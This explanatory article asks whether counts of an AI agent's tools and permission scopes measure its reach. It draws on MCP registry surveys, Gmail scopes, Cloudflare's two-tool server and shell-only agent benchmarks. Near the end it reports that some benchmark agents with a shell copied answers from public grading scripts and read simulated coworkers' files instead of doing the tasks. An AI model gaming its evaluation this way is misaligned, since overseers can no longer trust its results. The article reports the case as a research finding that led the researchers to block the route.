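# Counting Tools and Permission Scopes to Measure How Much an AI Agent Can Do

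## What the counts are supposed to measure

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, editing a document or running a program. The model itself produces only text, so to act it needs *tools*, which are functions that developers connect to it, and credentials that make outside services accept its requests. People who build, approve or regulate agents want to know how much a given agent could do, and the quickest measure is a count of its tools or of the permissions its access token carries. Researchers also count tools on a larger scale. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey for the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools.

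A count of tools or permission scopes is a proxy for the range of effects an agent could have. Whether it is a good proxy depends on facts about the tools that the count leaves out.

### How an agent acts

One example of an agent is an assistant connected to a Gmail mailbox. Google (2026) began rolling out its own connection for such assistants on May 1, 2026. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. An *MCP server* is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through this protocol. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, a description and a schema for the parameters it accepts. The agent's software fetches the list of tools and shows it to the model.

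Suppose the user asks for an email approving a marketing plan. The model writes a short structured request, a *tool call*, with the name of a tool (`create_draft`) and its arguments (recipient, subject, body). This does not yet change the mailbox. The software around the model then sends the request to the server, along with an access token that records what the user has allowed. In the current version of the standard, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published in July, requests do not rely on an earlier handshake. The server uses Gmail's programming interface, or API. A single operation that an API offers, such as "delete message", is an *endpoint* or *method*. If the token covers the operation, Gmail creates the draft and returns its ID, which the model receives as text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail catastrophically,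 makes the general point that being able to describe an action in text does not make a system able to perform it.

Permissions can also be counted, in units called *OAuth scopes*. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program gets a token instead, and each scope is a named permission on that token that allows a set of methods on a set of resources. In Google's list of Gmail scopes, `gmail.readonly` allows a program to view messages and settings, while `gmail.compose` allows it to manage drafts and send emails.

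Tools and scopes can differ, as they do on the Gmail server. Google's *MCP Reference* describes ten tools, which search and read threads, create and list drafts, and handle labels. None of them sends mail, but in its setup guide Google tells developers to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, and `gmail.compose` permits sending. Conversely, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the `label_message` tool needs either `gmail.modify` or the scope for full mailbox access, and the setup guide recommends neither. An agent with only the recommended scopes would have a labelling tool but no permission to use it.

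Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's *affordances* from its *permissions*. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. To post on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both a way to reach the site and permission to post there. An agent has *overprivilege* when it holds permissions that its stated task does not need. The drafting assistant has overprivilege because `gmail.compose`, the narrowest scope that `create_draft` accepts, also permits sending.

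### Breadth, capability and autonomy

A count of tools or scopes is meant to stand in for an agent's *reach*, the set of effects it could bring about with its tools, credentials and environment taken together. The agent's *action space* is the set of actions it can take in its environment, and *breadth* is how large and varied that set is. Ten Gmail tools give an agent the same action space in an empty test account as in a finance director's mailbox, but its reach is very different.

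A tool list is too narrow to assess on its own. In many cases, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the proper unit of assessment as the whole deployed system: model, controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and environment. In the paper's example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change the data directly, but its output can still lead to harm if it influences people or goes to another system with wider permissions.

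Breadth is distinct from the model's skill and from the agent's *autonomy*, which is how freely it may act without approval, though it is easy to confuse with both. According to Stein, autonomy depends on how someone has configured the agent, the ability to pursue complex goals depends mostly on the model and its memory, and the action space depends on the tools. The coding agent Claude Code has the same tools whether a developer sets it to ask before it acts or to skip the permission checks. Google's Workspace servers return prompts for a person to confirm certain sensitive calls, and removing those prompts would increase the agent's autonomy but not its breadth. Switching to a better model would improve the assistant's drafts but would not enable it to send them.

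Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They grade autonomy on six levels, from none to full, and treat *efficacy*, an agent's causal impact on its environment, as a separate dimension. A system that can only recommend trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. They note that the profile of the same underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and tools, so testing the model alone is not enough to determine how much the agent could do.

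The separation is less clean than these definitions suggest, because efficacy as defined includes the agent's own abilities, which matter a great deal for some tools. A *narrow tool* performs one fixed operation in a constrained environment, and its effects are much the same whichever model calls it. A *general-purpose tool*, such as a shell or a browser, accepts input that can express many different operations. A weak model may be unable to write the program that a strong one would run through the same shell. Reach is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the model's skill determines how close the agent gets to it.

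### Counting tools and counting effects

To compare a count with reach, reach needs a definition precise enough to reason about. Let E(t) be the set of effects available through tool t, given the agent's credentials and environment. An effect is either information the agent can obtain from the environment or a change it can make there. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) offers a useful sorting of tools:

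- A pure tool computes a result from its arguments alone.
- A read tool looks at the environment without changing it.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later.
- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it removes data, reaches other people or moves money.

*Write power*, the ability to create, change, send or delete, belongs to the last two. Pure tools have an empty E(t).

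An analyst has some freedom in deciding where one effect ends and the next begins. "Send an email" could count as one effect or as a separate effect for each possible email. Either choice works as long as the analyst applies it to both agents.

The set notation has a precedent in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), where every tool has a set of preconditions and a set of effects, and each use of a tool adds its effects to what the agent already has. For an agent with n tools, the union of the sets E(t) contains everything that at least one tool can do alone. Its size has two bounds:

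largest |E(t)| ≤ |union of all E(t)| ≤ sum of all |E(t)|

The lower bound holds because the union contains every individual set, including the largest. The union equals the largest set when one tool *subsumes* the rest, meaning it can do everything they can. The upper bound holds because adding up the sizes counts a shared effect once for every tool that has it. The union's size equals the sum only when no two tools share an effect.

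Effects also differ in importance, and permanently deleting a mailbox should count for more than reading a label. An analyst can give each effect a weight of zero or more and add the weights instead of counting the effects, and both bounds still hold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a different approach, *empowerment*, which measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. Empowerment is close to zero for an agent that can only observe. Computing it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, which is far easier to write for a board game than for a company's email.

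The union still leaves out effects that tools can produce only together. On the Gmail server, for example, `search_threads` finds threads and returns their IDs with snippets of text, but not the full messages. `get_thread` returns full messages, but only for a thread whose ID the agent already has. With both, an agent can find and read any conversation in the mailbox. If J is the set of effects that need two or more tools, then reach is the union of the E(t) and J. The lower bound still holds, but the upper bound does not, because J can be any size.

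Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, works out the logic of such combinations. In the smallest case, an agent that has both abilities u₁ and u₂ can obtain a third, v, but gains nothing from either one alone. A diagram of one-to-one arrows between abilities cannot represent this, because an arrow from either u₁ or u₂ to v would mean that ability was sufficient by itself. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) calls abilities like v *emergent*. Because of them, two components can each pass a safety check but fail it when combined. Spera grants that security researchers have known about this for decades and claims only to have made it precise for AI agents.

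Spera also looked for such joint dependencies in 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). These runs already used several tools, so the figure can't be generalized to all agents. It measures how many runs had a joint dependency, not how many new effects those dependencies produced. It does show that J is often not empty.

The count is just n. It holds no information about the size of any E(t), about how much the sets overlap, or about J.

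### When a count ranks two agents correctly

A count can still put two agents in the right order, and the notation shows when. Define three quantities for each agent:

- s is the average size of E(t) across its tools.
- u is the size of the union divided by the sum of the sizes. It equals 1 when tools share nothing and falls as they overlap.
- c is the size of the reach divided by the size of the union. It equals 1 when combinations add nothing and rises as they add more.

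Multiplying out, everything cancels except the reach:

size of reach = n × s × u × c

If two agents have the same s, u and c, the one with more tools has the larger reach. That gives four conditions.

**Items of similar size.** When tools are similar in size, no single tool can dominate the average s. Real tools rarely are. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools ranging from a calculator to a full desktop environment.

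Comparing counts across two systems requires the same *granularity* in both, meaning that their designers have divided the same functions equally finely into tools, methods or scopes. Google's server has separate tools for labelling a thread, unlabelling a thread, labelling a message and unlabelling a message. One tool with two extra parameters could do all four jobs, which would cut the count from ten to seven without making the mailbox any safer. Splitting a tool raises the number of tools (n) and lowers how much each one can do on average (s), but a count reflects only the change in n.

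A tool count is a better measure of how much an agent can do when the tools overlap little. Civic, a company with its own Gmail server, lists 11 tools for searching, reading, drafting, sending and labelling email. An agent connected to both this server and another Gmail server with 10 tools would have 21 tools, but most of them would do the same things to the same mailbox.

**Few new effects from combination.** Two agents have different values of c if one agent's tools feed into each other and the other's do not, even if neither list of tools looks unusual.

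The match does not have to be perfect, because a large difference in counts can outweigh a mismatch elsewhere. An agent with 30 tools has more reach than one with 10 unless the smaller agent's s × u × c is at least three times as large. With 11 tools against 10, as with Civic's server and Google's, a mismatch of a tenth is enough to spoil the ranking. The practical difference between these two servers is that Civic's can send mail. The one-tool margin is also smaller than the uncertainty in Google's count. Google's setup page for the Gmail server lists nine tools, the reference describes ten, and the entry for `label_message` refers to another, for marking messages as trash or spam.

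The rows below use invented numbers to show each condition failing. In every row, one agent has ten tools and the other has three, so the count always ranks the first agent higher.

| What differs | Reach of the ten-tool agent | Reach of the three-tool agent | Is the count's ranking right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every tool has 2 effects of its own | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Size: the three tools have 1, 1 and 500 effects | 20 | 502 | No |
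| Overlap: the ten tools all have the same 2 effects | 2 | 6 | No |
| Granularity: the three tools divide up the same 20 effects | 20 | 20 | No, they are equal |
| Combination: the three tools have 15 joint effects on top of their own 6 | 20 | 21 | No |

The second row is the most lopsided, and it stays lopsided however much the tools' effects overlap. By the two bounds, tools with 1, 1 and 500 effects have a union of between 500 and 502, while ten tools with 2 effects each have a union of between 2 and 20. The agent with three tools therefore has at least 25 times as many effects available through its tools as the agent with ten. For the ten tools to match the three, their combinations would have to produce at least 480 effects that none of the ten has alone.

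## How a count is taken, and why it is the default

The table above gives a tool count for each agent, but for a real agent, someone has to do the counting. The result depends on what they count, where they look for it, which duplicates they discard and whether they include tools not yet shown to the model.

### Choosing what to count

The Gmail assistant connects to one server, has ten tools and, if its developer follows Google's setup guide, holds two scopes. An analyst could also count the API endpoints behind the tools. That count may differ from the number of tools, because one tool can call several endpoints and several tools can call the same one.

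Servers are the easiest unit to count, but also the crudest. Afsar (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026) drew servers at random from the protocol's official registry, a public list that any developer can add to, and requested each one's tool list. Among the 195 servers that ran, the median had 8 tools and the largest had 300. Two agents with one server each can therefore have very different numbers of tools.

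An agent's scope count can change while it is working. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent, which lets an application ask for another scope when it needs one. An agent that starts a task with two scopes may finish with five, so a scope count needs a timestamp.

Another method counts the sensitive operations in a server's code instead of its tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace. It used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to match function calls against a list of sensitive operations. It found network calls in 1,438 applications, system calls (such as starting another program) in 1,237, file calls in 613 and memory calls in 25. This shows what a server can do more directly than a list of tool names does, but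 it is still coarse, because a fixed request to a weather service and an unrestricted web client both count as network access.

The same study shows how easily units get mixed up. One of its tables breaks down "API calls" by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and lists 1,837 for applications with ten stars or fewer. But the totals add up to 2,562, the number of applications, so the table almost certainly counts applications, not calls. Li and colleagues conclude that less popular applications make more use of dangerous functions. If the table counts applications, it suggests the opposite, since 45% of applications with up to ten stars make system calls, compared with 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars, though the second group has only 47 applications.

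### Finding the list

The most direct way to count a server's tools is to have a client send it a `tools/list` request, which returns the definition of each tool. This works only if the server runs. Of the 400 servers Afsar sampled, 195 completed the opening exchange, 150 failed it, 53 needed credentials and 2 had no package available. Afsar tried each server once and did not fix any that failed, so more of them might run if someone retried or repaired them. The sample also covers only servers that users install locally from npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. Such servers made up about 31% of the registry.

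Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry, covering 21,643 servers, and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Researchers who want more than a sample therefore read source code or READMEs, the files in which developers describe their projects. Kraishan recovered tool declarations from source code, as did Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*. Stein had a language model extract tools from READMEs.

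| Count | Source of the list | Tools | Servers or repositories with tools | Tools per server or repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar | Running servers | 2,766 | 195 | 14.2 |
| Kraishan | Source code | 69,027 | 4,238 | 16.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Source code | 87,564 | 4,962 | 17.6 |
| Stein | READMEs | 177,436 | 19,388 | 9.2 |

These researchers sampled different servers at different times, so the source of the list can't account for the whole spread. Still, the README average is the lowest, as one would expect if developers don't document every tool. Stein's instructions may have raised that average, because an item in a README is not always one tool. Stein told the model to list each distinct tool, function or capability that a README mentioned, and to look for commands and API endpoints too.

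The count also depends on the catalogue and the date. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) applied one extraction method to four marketplaces and got counts ranging from 3,771 to 12,541 tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that the official registry grew from 3,510 active servers on April 30, 2026 to 18,966 on July 28.

### Removing duplicates

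Developers often list the same server in several marketplaces, so adding up the marketplaces' totals would count many servers more than once. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the six largest catalogues it compared listed 49,658 servers in total. The researchers' crawler collected 17,630 raw entries, and they kept 8,401 projects after discarding placeholders, inactive copies and entries with no working code. They found 41.9% of projects in more than one marketplace.

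An analyst counting tools needs a rule for when two tools are the same. Matching names is too coarse, because two tools called `search` may look through different things. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports 7,894 cases of repeated tool names in a collection of 10,831 servers. Afsar required both the name and the full description to match, and found 10 duplicates among 2,766 tools. A looser test, based on similar wording, matched 2.8% of tools to another tool. Every match was between tools on the same server, where one developer had written a family of similar tools.

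Kim and colleagues compared code instead and reached a gloomier conclusion. For each of two similarity measures, they checked 20 pairs of MCP repositories from the most similar group, excluding pairs by the same developer. They found 12 clones on one measure and 17 on the other. They call cloning "pervasive", which seems strong because highly similar pairs involved only 764 of the 8,861 repositories on one measure and 648 on the other. Afsar notes that both sets of results could be right if people copy code and rewrite the descriptions.

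Neither method measures how much servers overlap in what they let an agent reach. Google's and Civic's Gmail servers overlap heavily, but they have different developers and different tool lists, so both methods could well keep all 21 tools. Conversely, two identical copies of a server give the agent access to two mailboxes if each copy connects to a different one.

Removing duplicates can change which of two collections is larger. Afsar examined two benchmarks that test how well models use tools. UltraTool contains 14,084 tool records and BFCL v4 contains 8,726. After removing exact duplicates, UltraTool has 2,032 tools and BFCL v4 has 2,724.

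### Tools that load on demand

Long tool lists take up space in the model's context and make it worse at picking the right tool, so some developers now hide most of the list until the model needs it. *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains how this works for Claude models. A developer can attach up to 10,000 deferred (hidden) tools to a request. At first the model sees only a search tool and any tools the developer didn't defer. To find another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the software adds the full definitions of the matches to its context, up to five by default.

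An agent might have three servers that offer 8, 46 and 300 tools (the median, 95th percentile and maximum in Afsar's sample), for a total of 354. If the developer defers all of them, the model starts with only the search tool and has six tools after a search that returns five matches. Those smaller counts matter for how much context the tools use, but the agent's reach is 354 tools, because it can find and call any of them without anyone granting it anything new.

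Other agent software hides tools in a similar way. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has an optional mode that replaces tools from MCP servers and plugins with three "bridge" tools, which the model uses to load the others. An auditor who read only the model's visible list would find the bridge tools and built-in tools such as a terminal, but miss the MCP and plugin tools. Even with a full list, counting entries can undercount tools. For example, Anthropic offers computer use and browser use as toolsets, in which one entry covers several tools that load together.

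A server's list can also be longer than the agent's. GitHub's MCP server turns on three groups of tools by default, for repositories, issues and pull requests, and users can turn on some or all of the others. In one GitHub setup that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, a gateway between the agent and the server exposes only the tools on a permitted list. The relevant count for measuring reach is therefore the number of tools available to the agent after every filter, including deferred tools.

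### Why people count anyway

All these choices can go into a short set of rules, so two people who apply them to the same list get the same number. The lists are machine-readable, so a program can apply the rules to thousands of servers. The July 2026 version of the standard made the lists easier to compare. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), list responses now have a fixed order, clients can store them for reuse, and the lists no longer vary from one connection to the next.

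Counting is also safe. Afsar collected 2,766 tool definitions without calling any tool that has side effects. Testing what those tools can do would have meant sending messages and deleting files.

Most measures that capture more than a count need someone to judge what each tool does, often from incomplete or inaccurate information. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found no such annotations on 58.8% of tools. Descriptions are more common, but *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 9.93% of tools had a description that did not match their code, and another 11.30% had no description at all. These problems don't affect a count, because each tool adds one to the total however it is annotated or described.

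There is a better argument for counting than convenience. When an agent gains a tool, its count rises by one and its reach cannot shrink. In the notation used earlier, the new tool adds its own set E(t) to the union, may add joint effects to J, and takes nothing away:

reach with the new tool ⊇ reach without it

When a developer only adds tools, the count rises and the agent's reach never shrinks, so a rising count is a fair reason to review the agent again. But a developer who replaces ten narrow tools with one shell lowers the count by nine and may greatly increase the reach.

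Counts are also easy to publicize. Unified.to, a company that sells software integrations, advertises an MCP server with more than 22,000 tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents, gives its size as 70 servers and 527 tools.

### The survey of 177,436 tools

The largest count so far is Stein's survey, which used public tools as evidence of what people do with agents. Stein gathered 73,338 possible servers from GitHub, Smithery (a registry of MCP servers) and two well-known lists, then removed duplicates and projects with no stars. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and also dropped servers whose README or description did not clearly define any tools. That left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools.

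These filters favour servers that somebody noticed and documented. Tools that companies build for their own use are missing altogether, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

In January 2025 the catalogue had about 4,888 tools, so it grew 36-fold in 13 months. Stein reconstructed the January figure by dating each tool to when its server was created. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the README as it stood on October 1, 2025. A tool that a developer added in August to a server created in January therefore counts towards January, which makes growth look slower than it was. Servers that developers deleted before Stein collected the data would be missing from the January figure, which would make growth look faster.

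Tools also take less work to write now, which may partly explain why the catalogue has grown. Stein looked for traces of AI coding agents in each project's first month and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

Stein writes that agents have access to 36 times more public tools than a year before. These are tools that could be connected to an agent, much as a phone owner could install any app in the store. An individual agent has only the tools on the servers that someone has connected to it, often just one. Guo and colleagues examined 341 MCP clients, the programs that link agents to servers, in 2025 and found that 80.9% supported only one server connection. If that server is of median size by Afsar's figures, it gives the agent eight tools, whether the public catalogue contains 5,000 or 177,000.

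Even for trends across the whole catalogue, a raw increase needs a baseline. As part of a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein counted servers that can carry out payments and found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The number of these servers rose 34-fold, but the number of tools in the catalogue rose 36-fold over the same period, so the increase gives little reason to think that payments became a larger part of the catalogue.

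### Published tools and downloaded tools

Stein could also compare what developers publish with what people install, because monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, its Python counterpart, were available for 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools. The survey sorts tools by direct impact, using a taxonomy from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it and action tools change something outside the agent. It separately classifies tools as narrow or general-purpose.

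| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools make up almost two-thirds of downloads and general-purpose tools nearly half, although a count of the catalogue alone would suggest that agents mostly look things up and that general-purpose tools are a minor category. The difference is even larger for "official" servers, which registered companies publish. They have 8,469 of the tools, just under 5%, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

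Part of this difference comes from the unit of counting. General-purpose servers are 21% of servers but have only 14.3% of tools, or about six tools each, compared with about ten for a narrow server. Counting tools instead of servers therefore makes the general-purpose share look smaller, although each general-purpose tool can do more.

The two measures also show different trends. Over the 16 months of the survey, general-purpose servers stayed near 21% of published servers but rose from 41% to 50% of monthly downloads, a shift that counting published servers alone would have missed. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

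### How far to trust the download figures

A download records that someone installed a package, not that an agent called a tool, and the install may come from an automated setup that repeats it on every new virtual machine. Download counts also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein checked the figures against Smithery, which records uses, and found that downloads tilt modestly towards developers, with IT tools making up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery.

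Converting server downloads into tool usage creates a less obvious problem. Nobody knows which tools people call after installing a server, so the survey counts each install as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a browser server with 20 action tools (click, type, scroll and so on), and 100 people install a search server with 2 perception tools. Half the installs are for action, but the survey would count 2,000 uses for the browser server and 200 for the search server, giving action tools 91% of usage. If the browser's developer then merged the 20 tools into one that takes the type of action as a parameter, the browser server would get 100 uses and the action share would fall to 33%, even though people had installed the same servers and done the same things with them.

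The survey's tables show this granularity effect. IT servers account for 90% of downloads when each install counts once, and 94% when each install counts once per tool. The shift is small, but it could be larger for action tools, for which the survey gives no equivalent pair of figures. The 64.8% figure suggests that action tools dominate downloads, but their exact share is uncertain.

Downloads are also highly concentrated. On npm, the top 1% of servers (13 servers) account for 79.3% of downloads, or about 6% each on average. Stein acknowledges that the shares could move by several percentage points if the model misclassified even one or two of these servers.

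That possibility is most serious for generality, because the labels are unreliable. Six experts each labelled 100 servers as narrow or general-purpose, and agreed with the model 72% of the time. The model labelled about 21% of servers general-purpose, so a person who answered "narrow" every time would agree with it about 79% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.3, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.7 for the split into perception, reasoning and action. The experts checked a random sample of servers, so it probably included few or none of the 13 that dominate npm.

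The survey classifies whole servers as general-purpose or narrow, on the reasoning that a server's tools usually all work in the same environment. The instructions to the model include the example of Desktop Commander, a server for controlling a computer. Its `execute_command` tool runs any shell command, while `kill_process` stops one running program, but both count as general-purpose. The 14.3% therefore includes some narrow tools that share a server with a general-purpose one, and it leaves out any general-purpose tool on a server that the model labelled narrow.

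Stein also points out that a count can't show what a general-purpose tool is used for, a problem that better labels would not solve. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use, so a count of such tools gives some idea of where agents are handling money. A browser tool could be for booking flights or filing taxes, and a count can't distinguish the two. If general-purpose tools continue to spread, Stein writes, "tracking tools will be increasingly uninformative on sector-specific rollouts". Stein suggests also monitoring published *skills*, which are written workflows that direct an agent's general-purpose tools towards a particular job. Stein expects the method to stop working altogether if agents start to build their own tools as they need them, since those tools would never appear in a public list.

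## When one tool does the work of hundreds

A general-purpose tool adds one to a tool count, the same as a tool that labels an email. Servers offering general-purpose tools accounted for nearly half of downloads in Stein's survey.

### A parameter that holds a program

A narrow tool performs one operation, and its parameters set the details. On the Gmail server, `get_thread` takes a thread ID. A different ID returns a different conversation, but no ID will make the tool delete a message or open a calendar. A shell tool may also have just one parameter, but its value is a program. A program can run several operations in a row, repeat them for every file in a folder, choose each step based on the result of the last, and contact services that aren't listed as tools.

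In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents write in that parameter. They gave some agents only bash, a widely used shell. On a benchmark of office work, the median call contained four commands, and 94% of calls combined commands or used other programming features. On a second benchmark, 68% of calls contained markers of a loop or a condition.

In the earlier notation, E(t) for a shell is every effect that a program could produce in the shell's environment. The shell therefore covers any narrow tool whose operation a program could carry out there. It also covers effects that require several narrow tools together. For example, finding and reading a conversation takes two Gmail tools, but one script with access to the mailbox can do both.

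Suppose the email assistant gains a shell that can reach the internet and read the assistant's Gmail token. The assistant's tool count rises from ten to eleven. None of the original ten tools sends mail, but the token permits it, so the assistant could now email anyone by running a short command that calls Gmail's API.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests. An agent with 83 tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. Another agent had only a terminal, which gave it a shell and a file system. It made formatting mistakes and tried addresses that did not exist, but eventually found the right endpoint and placed the order.

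### Cloudflare's two tools

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has an API with more than 2,500 endpoints. It first built separate MCP servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools, but could not keep up with the API. In 2026 it released a single server for the whole API. *Code Mode*, a post by Carey on the company's blog, describes how it works.

The server launched with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Each has a schema with a single string field, `code`, which holds a JavaScript function. The function looks through the API's specification in `search` and sends requests to the API in `execute`.

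This is close to a controlled experiment, because the API stays the same while the list of tools changes. Cloudflare gives these figures in its documentation:

| Design | Tools | Tokens taken up by tool definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint, full schemas | 2,594 | about 1,170,000 |
| One tool per endpoint, required parameters only | 2,594 | about 244,000 |
| `search` and `execute` | 2 | about 1,000 |

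Cloudflare chose this design to save tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The server with 2,594 tools is hypothetical, so the table compares two ways of describing an API, not the performance of two agents.

Carey works through an example in which a user asks an agent to protect a website from DDoS attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic. The agent first learns from the documentation that it needs firewall and DDoS rules. It then makes four tool calls:

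1. It calls `search` with code that picks out the endpoints for firewalls and sets of rules. The result is a list of ten operations.
2. It calls `search` again to inspect one operation's schema, and learns the names of the stages at which Cloudflare can apply rules.
3. It calls `execute` to list the website's existing sets of rules, and finds that DDoS and firewall rules are already there.
4. It calls `execute` again to fetch the settings for both, with two requests in one call.

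The requests in the last two steps all use GET, the web's standard method for reading, but six of the ten operations from the first search change something. To use one, the agent would call `execute` again with a different method and path in the string, such as PATCH and the address of a rule. The same tool can therefore be a read tool, a write tool or a destructive tool, depending on the text the model puts in one field, so nobody could classify it from its definition alone.

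The case shows that tool count and reach are different. The number of tools, n, falls by a factor of about 1,300, while the API behind them and the agent's reach stay the same. Since reach is n × s × u × c, the product s × u × c must rise by the same factor. Almost all of that rise comes from `execute`, because `search` only reads the specification.

Second, an agent's reach can grow while its tool count stays fixed. When Cloudflare adds a product, `search` can find the new endpoints and `execute` can call them without any new tool definitions. A company that reviewed its agents only when they gained a tool would never review this one, even if the agent's token already covered the new product.

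The tool count can also rise even when an agent can do almost nothing new. Cloudflare later added a third tool, `docs`, which searches its developer documentation. This raised the count by half but gave agents no new write access. Cloudflare's comparison table still lists two tools.

### What Vercel removed from its data agent

The best-known example of replacing tools with a shell comes from Vercel, a web hosting company. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL queries. In December 2025, Qu reported in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* that the team had replaced most of d0's specialised tools with bash. On a test of five questions, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%, the average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and the agent used 37% fewer tokens.

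Accounts differ on how many tools Vercel removed. Qu writes that the team cut the agent down to one tool, but the code in the post lists 17 tools before the change and two after it, `ExecuteCommand` (the shell) and `ExecuteSQL`. `ExecuteSQL` was already among the 17, so the team removed 16 tools, kept one and added one. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) gives the old total as 18 but names the same 17.

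The new design answered only one more question out of five than the old one. ZenML wrongly calls this improvement statistically significant. Only one of the ten attempts failed, and if the two designs were equally good, that failure was as likely to occur with the old design as with the new one. ZenML also suggests that a newer model may explain part of the gain, but Qu's code specifies Claude Opus 4.5 for both designs. The drop in time and tokens is more persuasive, though five questions are still very few, and one of them took the old agent 724 seconds.

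It is also doubtful that d0's reach grew much. Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst Agent* is a public template for the same design. Its shell only explores files that describe the database, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), and a separate tool runs the queries. Vercel says d0 queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema. Many of the old tools, such as `GenerateAnalysisPlan` and `FormatResults`, seem from their names to have organised the model's work without touching data. If so, most of the 16 tools that Vercel removed added little or nothing to reach. The shell may have added something, since Qu's code sets no network rules for the sandbox.

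So d0 shows that a shell can replace many specialised tools, but not that the new agent can do more to Vercel's data than the old one could.

### Larger comparisons

Mak and colleagues ran a much larger test with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using two benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company and has 174 tasks. The researchers wrote 60 tools for it, covering chat, file storage, code hosting, project management and local files. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 20 tools. The agents received the same tasks but had different ways of acting.

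| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany score (Opus / GPT) | APEX-Agents score (Opus / GPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tools only | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Shell only | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |
| Shell and listed tools | 67.2% / 66.3% | 47.2% / 45.5% |
| Programs that can call only the listed tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 40.1% / 37.8% |

Agents with only the shell outscored agents with only the 60 tools, but the third row is more direct evidence that the shell can do most of what those tools do. Adding all 60 tools to the shell changed the average score by −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9). On APEX-Agents the change was −0.2 points (−2.4 to +1.9). If the tools had offered much that the shell could not do, agents with both should have solved noticeably more tasks.

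A score is still an indirect measure of reach. When an agent completes a task, the effects it needed must have been available, but when it fails, the model may simply have made a mistake. Mak and colleagues noticed better evidence during development. Some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public code repository, instead of doing the work. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. A list of the 60 tools would not have revealed the first shortcut, because it included nothing for downloading files from the public internet. The researchers then blocked the repository and encrypted the coworker files, which reduced the shell's reach but left the tool count at one.

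Bechard and colleagues used existing MCP servers instead of writing their own tools. They tested four models on 729 tasks across ServiceNow, the code-hosting platform GitLab and the business software ERPNext. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | Tasks the tools could express | Success with those tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
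| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 127 of 192 | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 197 of 207 | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% |

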